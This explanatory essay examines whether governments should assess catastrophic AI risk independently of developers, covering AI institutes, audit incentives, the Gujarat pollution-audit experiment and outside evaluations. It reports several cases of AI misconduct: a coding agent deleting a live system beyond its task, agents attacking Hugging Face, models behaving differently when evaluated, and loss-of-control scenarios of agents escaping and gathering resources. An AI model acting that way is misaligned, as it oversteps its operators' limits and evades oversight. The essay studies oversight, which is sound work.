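# Should governments assess catastrophic AI risks independently of the companies that build AI?

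## What would make a government assessment of AI catastrophe independent?

Since late 2023, a handful of governments have tested frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm or let a model escape human control. Developers are the companies that train and release these models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and a few others. A harm is catastrophic if it is on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of critical systems such as power and water supply. Officials use the tests, along with intelligence and expert knowledge, to judge how likely and how severe such a harm is. That judgement is the assessment, and the body that makes it is the assessor.

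An assessor is independent to the extent that it can choose its questions, reach its findings and report them without the consent of those who gain or lose by them. Developers with products to launch have an obvious interest in the findings, but governments have interests too. They want their own companies to lead, they buy the models, and some of their agencies would like to use the abilities that assessors look for. An assessor could therefore be free of developers' influence and still be heavily exposed to the government's.

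### The harms that governments look for

Four of the five main dangers are forms of misuse. In biology, the worry is that a model could coach a person with modest training through work that now takes specialist experience, so that more people could turn a pathogen into a weapon. The same worry applies to toxic agents and chemical weapons. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the material is scarce, and assessors want to know whether a model reveals design knowledge that states keep secret or makes the material easier to get.

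Cyber risk, the risk that models will find and exploit flaws in software, has recently influenced policy the most. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, attributes a change in US policy largely to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is notably good at finding and exploiting severe flaws. Anthropic released it to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and was expanding access to about 200 in June.

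The fifth danger, loss of control, needs no malicious user. An AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escapes the computers it runs on and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an organisation properly installs an agent, the agent pursues its task beyond what anyone intended, and staff check it less and less because it is useful. The paper's example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, it was given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient way to do so, and caused a 13-hour outage. This was far from a catastrophe, but the mechanism is the one the paper warns about.

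An assessor needs a threat model for each danger, which is an account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and which steps an AI model would make easier. Without one, a test score means little. For example, a model that does well on virology exam questions may not help with the step where real attempts fail.

### Testing, assessing, auditing, regulating

People use "testing", "risk assessment", "auditing" and "regulation" almost interchangeably, but a company can influence each at a different point. Suppose a developer has trained a model with a strong grasp of virology. A tester gives the model tasks under set conditions and scores its answers. A risk assessor judges how much the measured ability adds to the danger in the world, which depends on who would try to misuse it, what else they would need, how long the developer's safeguards would hold, and how many people could die. An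 auditor checks whether the company keeps its own promises, such as blocking answers about dangerous pathogens or protecting the model's files from theft. A regulator makes rules for the developer and can punish it for breaking them.

A public body may do only one of these, or do one well and another badly. Excellent testers will produce a poor assessment if they have no intelligence about who wants a weapon, and an auditor can give the highest rating to a company that faithfully follows a weak procedure.

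### The assessors

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in the days around the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at the start of November 2023. The British government turned a small expert taskforce into its AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already specialized in measurement. The American institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments for researchers to evaluate emerging risks.

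It has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new emphasis on American competitiveness and foreign threats. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). The second change came after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). NIST now describes its mandate under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI, to keep the older abbreviation, makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities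 that may threaten national security, and is the industry's main government contact for testing.

The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings in expertise that a standards institute lacks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it began in November 2024, chaired by the institute, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They work on test methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker. The taskforce's remit includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

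The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave it a central part in judging cyber risk. Several agencies are to design a secret benchmarking process and set the level of measured capability at which a model gets different treatment. The NSA's director then decides which models reach that level and become "covered frontier models", which puts testing, assessment and the assignment of a legal status in one office. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) counts the director's power to make this decision among the order's four notable features.

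The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department, maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. This work gives it a role in assessing AI, because hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories is legally allowed to know whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power of its own to compel developers to do anything. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, rather than bias or free speech.

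Unlike all of these, the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is part of a regulator. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce what it calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

Both national institutes dropped "safety" from their names within three years of the summit. So did the international body they belong to, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. A new name need not change the work. UK AISI and CAISI still run joint tests, and both still test for weapons-related abilities. But the American change of 2025 did alter the institute's stated purpose.

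### How far the industry is a regulated one

The term "regulated industry" fits AI only loosely. An authority must certify an aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it, but no American or British authority has to certify a frontier model before its release. Most government testing in the two countries depends on voluntary agreements with developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing forms of oversight. It classes UK AISI as pre-deployment evaluation, the EU's AI Act as comprehensive regulation, and the companies' own commitments as self-governance.

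The American government has defended the voluntary arrangement as a matter of principle. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of the June order, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. Developers can legally stay out of the scheme, but those that join give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days, and Mondaq calls the shorter period a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation camps.

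The European Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Under the AI Act's timetable, it has been able to use these powers since August 2026. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can start a legal procedure, whereas CAISI or UK AISI may have to end the test.

### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Much of this work takes place in secret, under rules far older than AI. Officials classify information when they formally decide that its disclosure would harm national security. American officials use three grades, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to whether they expect a leak to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. But under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone works it out, without any official's decision. Britain has a similar system of grades.

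An agency decides whether to give a person a security clearance after investigators look into their finances, foreign ties and conduct. The clearance lets that person see material up to a given classification level, but only if they also need the information for a particular task, a rule called need-to-know. A virologist with a Top Secret clearance may be allowed to read the assessment of a model's biological risk but not the one on cyber-attacks.

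The questions used to test an AI model can be as sensitive as the answers, because they would show an adversary which steps the experts think are hard. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts a version of this reason for keeping the cyber benchmark secret, since publishing it would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that secrecy also keeps a model's score from the public, from many of the security professionals who defend critical infrastructure, and possibly from the people who built the model, if they lack a clearance. Secrecy makes it hard for a company to soften a finding it isn't allowed to read, but it also lets the government choose who can read the finding and therefore who can object to it.

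### Six lines of independence

An assessor can depend on others for its mandate, money, staff, access to models, choice of method and freedom to report. It can depend on a developer for any of these, or on a ministry or a president.

The mandate determines which questions the assessor may ask. It would tie the assessor to a developer if every test required a contract listing what the testers could look for, or if the assessor also had to help the industry succeed. CAISI partly has the second problem. NIST lists among CAISI's tasks guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and NIST (2026), in slides from March, put support for the spread of AI through the American economy first among its focus areas. CAISI is also under political direction. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", for which its mandate gives cybersecurity, biosecurity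 and chemical weapons as examples. The examples omit loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance. The March slides also reproduce instructions to NIST from the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025, including one to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

Developers could fund an assessor through fees or grants, or less visibly through free computing power. Bollinger and colleagues want a monitoring body for loss of control that is independent of frontier developers, and they rank sustained funding from outside the industry above every other structural measure. They also want the body to be independent of any single country's jurisdiction, which a public budget does not provide. Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so whoever writes the budget can shrink them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth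 of its British counterpart's allocation, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Independent staff are hard to find because few people can test a frontier model well, and developers employ many of them. A tester who holds shares in the company, is on loan from it or hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. A politician who can dismiss the assessor's head at will can also put pressure on the rest of the staff. CAISI's director lost the post within days of being hired in April 2026.

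Voluntary testers depend on developers most for access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone stripped its protections. But a developer could also send the model late, send a weaker version or send nothing. A civilian tester may also depend on another government agency, if it needs results that the NSA holds.

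An assessor depends on the company for its methods if it simply runs the tests that the company wrote. It may also need the company's permission to run its own. Testers have to try to break a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, but developers' terms of service generally forbid this. CAISI's agreements waive the ban, according to the NIST slides, so even its most adversarial methods depend on the developer's permission. An assessor with permission may still lack the skill to evaluate the system. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer able to evaluate the system independently, and that this condition becomes harder to meet as models outgrow their examiners' abilities. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. If it holds, an assessor could still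 be wrong even if it were independent on all six lines.

An assessor most obviously lacks the freedom to report when a company can veto or delay publication. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for sharing results confidentially, partly so that developers can fix their safeguards. Some of this confidentiality is justified, because a full account of how to get weapons advice out of a model would show others how to do it. Governments can also silence an assessor. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

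An assessor can be independent in some ways and not in others. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the Chinese models on which NIST has published findings, and after June it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed neither company's consent to test them or publish the results. It does not have that freedom with American developers' unreleased models. But CAISI was less clearly independent of the administration's aims, because the instruction to study Chinese models came from the President's Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race".

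## Why not leave the assessment to the developers and the auditors they hire?

Developers already test their own models before release, and some invite or pay outside specialists to check the results. A government with its own assessor repeats part of this work at public expense, usually with less knowledge of the models, so it needs a good reason not to rely on what the companies find.

### The conflict of interest

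The case for a separate assessor has three premises:

1. A developer gains from a finding that its model is safe.
2. People outside the company cannot check the finding.
3. If the finding is wrong, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in it.

A developer's own assurance is weak evidence of safety if the developer gains from a favorable finding, outsiders can't repeat its tests, and others would bear part of the loss from a catastrophe. In that case, someone who gains nothing from the answer should make the assessment or at least be able to check it. All three conditions are necessary. A developer with nothing to gain would have no motive to distort its findings. If outsiders could repeat its tests, they would catch it doing so. A company that bore the whole loss would want an accurate answer for its own protection, whatever it told the public.

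AI companies clearly stand to gain from favorable assessments. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. An alarming finding about a flagship model would be expensive at such a time. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

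The employees also wrote that their companies knew a great deal about the limits of their systems and safeguards, but had only weak obligations to tell governments about them and none to tell civil society. The EU has since gained the power to demand such information, but the public still sees little of it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas and advised the state to "trust but verify". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether they softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would only partly solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

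As for the loss, the victims of an engineered pathogen or a failed power grid need never have used the model.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that experts' biases can affect which evidence they notice and pursue, even when they don't intend it. They point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. A developer's safety team has to decide when to stop testing, whether an odd result is a fluke, and how to word the summary. If it resolves each doubt slightly in the company's favour, its finding will be too optimistic, even if everyone involved is sincere.

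### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that nobody understands a model as well as the people who built it, and that they suffer too if it does harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, described both arguments in a 2023 Marketplace interview, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* She said that company leaders often claim good regulation takes hands-on experience of building models, and that companies want to reduce harm because people avoid harmful products. She was not persuaded, and compared the idea to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. The comparison is a little unfair, because oil companies profit from what does the damage, whereas an AI developer would much prefer that nobody used its model to make a weapon.

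Developers' claim to superior knowledge is largely true. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. She presents this as a reason to worry about independent testing, but it also supports the developers' case, since an assessor who knows less will miss more. This is a reason to use what developers know, but it doesn't establish who should judge it. Pharmaceutical companies run the trials of their own drugs, and a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Kalkar and colleagues cite the economist Steven Shavell, who argued in 1983 that those who engage in a risky activity know more about the risk than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

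Liability ought to correct this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. It works reasonably well for modest harms but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could pay to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Removing that risk is worth up to $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company's shareholders, because the company can lose only what it owns. The victims would also have to prove in court that the disaster would not have happened without the model, which could be very hard if an attacker had also used textbooks and other software.

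Insurance might fill some of the gap, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster will ask for evidence before it sells a policy. But insurers have been asking governments to rule on whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly either way, and to insist on explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

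Concern for reputation gives developers some reason to accept outside scrutiny, but in two recent cases at OpenAI the pressure came after something had gone wrong. The company let outside researchers investigate after its agents attacked another company in July 2026, and it announced a further set of outside assessors that autumn, after months of security failures and falling public approval. Reputation is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because a careless company can look careful for a very long time. A company that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have about a 60% chance of getting through fifty years without one.

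### Hired auditors and the Gujarat experiment

A developer can hire an outside auditor, as companies do for their accounts, but the auditor then depends on the developer for its next contract. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgage securities received the highest rating, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, and investors relied on it until the housing market collapsed. But the crisis had many causes, and we can't test whether it would have gone differently if the agencies had been paid another way.

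Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, could make that kind of comparison because they changed the audit rules for some factories but not others. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

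Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings, and the regulator thought the reports useless and barely looked at them. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports.

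The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
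- In the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those of the backcheckers. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit on particles in the air, but the backcheckers found 59% over it. The auditors placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

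| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that backcheckers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants that had neither chosen nor paid it, so the improvement cannot be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

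Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across all pollutants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator ordered closures and cut off electricity mainly at plants far over the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the average fall, and capping them shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

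### How much of this applies to AI

Gujarat's audit market was cheap and openly corrupt, and nobody has shown the same of AI evaluation. Evaluators of frontier models are few and well known, and they care about their reputations. Duflo and colleagues expect audits to be more accurate in markets with only a few firms, where a reputation for quality is worth more. But they add that in the United States such markets have not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight. Highly paid professionals in New York seem to respond to the same incentives as pollution auditors in Ahmedabad. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

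Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor can matter more than who the auditor is, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers pay into a compulsory fund and that an administrator choose and pay the evaluators.

The backchecks are much harder to copy for AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and learn whether the first team told the truth. A second team of AI auditors could only rerun the test and check the score. That could expose fabricated results but would do little about a badly chosen test, such as exam questions that reveal little about real attempts. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

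Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and an environmental engineer can measure wastewater in much the same way from one factory to the next. But an AI evaluator may need weeks to learn how a particular developer's systems work. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

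Plants also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, whereas in Britain and the United States an alarming assessment of an AI model mostly leads to no punishment. The researchers tested their reforms only together, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, the pay or the backchecks. They also warned that auditors and backcheckers might begin to collude if the scheme ran for longer than two years. The experiment is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but it does not show that government employees should do the testing, because the auditors were still private firms.

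### Who sets the terms when a developer invites outsiders

Outside evaluators get to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal systems because the company lets them in or hires them, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that the company controls the terms either way. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would gain from more auditing, but the events of autumn 2026 largely support their account.

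In the most prominent case, the outside investigators were short of time from the start. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Reuters, they were to have two days on site. They ended up with six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

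OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI did not need to threaten them to have this influence. They wanted developers to keep inviting outsiders, much as an auditor in Gujarat wanted plants to keep hiring it, though unlike the auditor they disclosed the influence to their readers.

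The right to publish became an open dispute soon afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

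Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who has seen how a model was trained could take the method to a rival. One proposal is to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But a reader of the evaluation may need information that the company regards as a trade secret to judge the risk. Suppose an evaluator believes that a new training method taught a model to hide its reasoning. The evaluator could hardly explain the danger without describing the method. A contract that Reuters saw would let the developer forbid this, because it bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

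The scope of the work is also up for negotiation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. When the company announced agreements with four of them in November, the terms were narrower and varied from one to the next:

- OpenAI said that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR itself had proposed. In October METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's, including training code.
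- Apollo Research was to work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and would choose which staff Apollo could interview.
- Transluce could use only models and documents, and speak only to researchers, that OpenAI had approved in advance.
- Goodfire was to have "deep access", which nobody defined.

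These details come from a hostile article in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article took most of them from the parties' own announcements. The agreements still let evaluators learn more than they could from public information. Four months inside a company should reveal far more than a few days of questioning a finished model. But a developer that can choose the evaluators, documents and interviewees could avoid an unwelcome finding in several ways without censoring a report.

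### What suppressed alarms do to a clean result

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Of 2,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 1,800 safe. The test would miss 40 of the dangerous models and correctly clear 1,710 of the safe ones, so 40 of the 1,750 models it cleared would be dangerous. A clear result therefore reduces the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.3%.

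Now suppose that the assessor suppresses half of all alarms, at random, and reports those models as clear. That removes 125 of the test's 250 alarms, 80 about dangerous models and 45 about safe ones. The assessor now reports 1,875 models as clear, and 120 of them are dangerous, so a cleared model has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous, nearly three times as high as before. In Gujarat, more than half of violations went unreported under the old system. Backcheckers found about 44% of readings over the limit and auditors reported only about 15%, which means they missed or left out roughly two in three violations.

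| | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms reported | 40 | 1,710 | 2.3% |
| Half of alarms suppressed | 120 | 1,755 | 6.4% |
| All alarms reported, but the test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 120 | 1,710 | 6.6% |

Published alarms remain as believable as ever, since 64% of the models that the assessor publicly flags are dangerous in both of the first two cases. Suppressing alarms makes only the clear results less believable, and those are the results a developer wants people to believe. An outsider cannot tell an honest clear result from one that hides an alarm, so someone who thinks the assessor equally likely to be honest or to suppress half its alarms should put the chance of danger after a clear result at about 4.4%. This hurts careful developers too, because a company with a safe model and an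 honest assessor cannot get full credit for the result. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to want an assessor whom other people trust.

In the last row of the table, the assessor reports every alarm, but its test catches only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because the testers had too little time, incomplete records or too little skill. Its clear results are slightly less reliable than those of the skilled assessor who suppresses half of all alarms. A developer can therefore weaken a clear result as much by restricting access as by censoring the report, and a government assessor that is fully independent but bad at testing would be no improvement.

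## What speaks against a government assessor, and who else could do the work?

The easiest argument to make against a government assessor is that it might be incompetent. Even a fully independent agency would add little if it tested badly.

### Skill and speed

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI under which CAISI would test the most capable models before their release. Khan (2026) reviewed each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She found that the government lacks access to models, up-to-date methods and the people who know how to use them. A draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its present budget, but Khan expects staff to remain the bottleneck. Running tests on a finished model costs fairly little, but few people can design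 good tests, and they can earn much more in industry.

A slow agency could also hold up every product launch. OpenAI proposed a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would then constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded. She would prefer a time-limited extension, though developers might reasonably fear that an overworked agency would use it every time.

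But private assessors face the same shortage of skilled people. Khan writes that there is no meaningful pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI, so a private market would have to hire from the same few people. Governments also have some choice over how much money an assessor gets, as Britain's far larger budget for UK AISI shows. The skills shortage is a good reason to give any new assessor its duties gradually, but it is a weak argument for making the assessor private.

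### A government with its own stake

A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals has a reason to report low risks. An intelligence agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills may prefer to keep their extent secret. A president who dislikes a company might welcome an alarming report about it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible template for AI. The participants liked how the panel combines independently built models, but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates.

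Recent court decisions strengthen the objection in the United States. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that two Supreme Court cases will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission.

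Defenders of a government assessor can reply that the state's interests differ from the developer's. A government has to deal with the aftermath of a disaster, and some of its agencies exist to prevent one. If a developer and an agency with different motives both find a model safe, that is better evidence than the developer's word alone. This reply is weakest in a race with a foreign rival, when the company and the government both want the model released quickly. It is a much better argument for making a government assessor one of several checks than for making it the only one.

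### False assurance and shared mistakes

People may trust an official result more than a private one, so a bad official test can do more damage. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If industry effectively wrote the tests, the government would be lending its authority to industry's preferences, and she would prefer a more modest body without that authority. To avoid this, she wants CAISI to keep the final say over its methods, publish them and let outsiders validate them.

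Better procedures can't fully solve the problem, because nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophes against a record of past ones. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood models, which forecasters can compare with flood records. Researchers can still test parts of an AI forecast, for example by giving novice hackers a model and a task and checking whether the model helps them as much as the assessor predicted. This would test one step in the threat model and leave the others uncertain. Private assessors have the same difficulty, but it is easier to forget when an assessment is official.

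A single assessor also has nobody to catch its mistakes. In the previous section's example, one model in ten is dangerous, and a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If two assessors use tests of this quality and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models will get past both. A model that both clear then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.3% after one test. But nearly 10% of safe models will set off at least one false alarm. If both assessors use the same questions and make the same mistakes, the second won't catch any dangerous models that the first missed.

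Using different methods therefore matters more than having many assessors, and the government doesn't have to be the only one. Even under OpenAI's proposal, companies could share a model with other testers before or during CAISI's review. Keeping the government's tests secret makes it harder for other testers to choose methods that catch what those tests miss.

### When a review becomes a licence

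The White House ruled out compulsory licensing in its June order, and OpenAI's proposal would make testing compulsory without letting CAISI block a release. Opponents can answer that the review could still work much like a licence, because a company that wants to sell to banks and government departments would find it hard to launch a model against an official warning. Small companies may suffer most. Khan compares the tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it joins the frontier developers. The burden would depend on the threshold and on who paid, and OpenAI's proposal specified neither.

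A high threshold and free testing would reduce that burden. But Khan says that without the power to block deployments, CAISI would in practice be a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. That may be enough for modest risks, but she notes that a lawsuit after a catastrophe would not undo the harm. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a scheme modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

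The best way to preserve an assessor's independence is to have someone else decide whether to stop a product. Lobbyists have less reason to target testers who can only report a danger, and whoever can stop the product has to justify ignoring them. The review is still burdensome, but this keeps the debate over licensing separate from whether the government should know the risk.

### What 24 experts told RAND

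Some experts doubt that compulsory measures are worth pursuing. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study for RAND, an American research non-profit. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 kinds of law and policy that might give developers reasons to make a catastrophe less likely. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panellists usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

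The experts ranked incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what among the least promising. But they weren't enthusiastic about the top-ranked measures either. They were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and had become more sceptical about feasibility by the end.

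Politics probably explains much of the ranking. The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. Compulsory audits need a law, someone to enforce it and enough qualified auditors, whereas companies can adopt a voluntary standard without waiting for Congress. An expert could therefore believe audits would work and still rank them low.

Audits did much better in a larger survey with a different question. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, including specialists in weapons and critical infrastructure, on which of 27 measures would reduce risks and be technically feasible. Third-party audits before deployment were among the three that stood out. The two results are compatible, because a technically sound measure can still have no political chance of being adopted.

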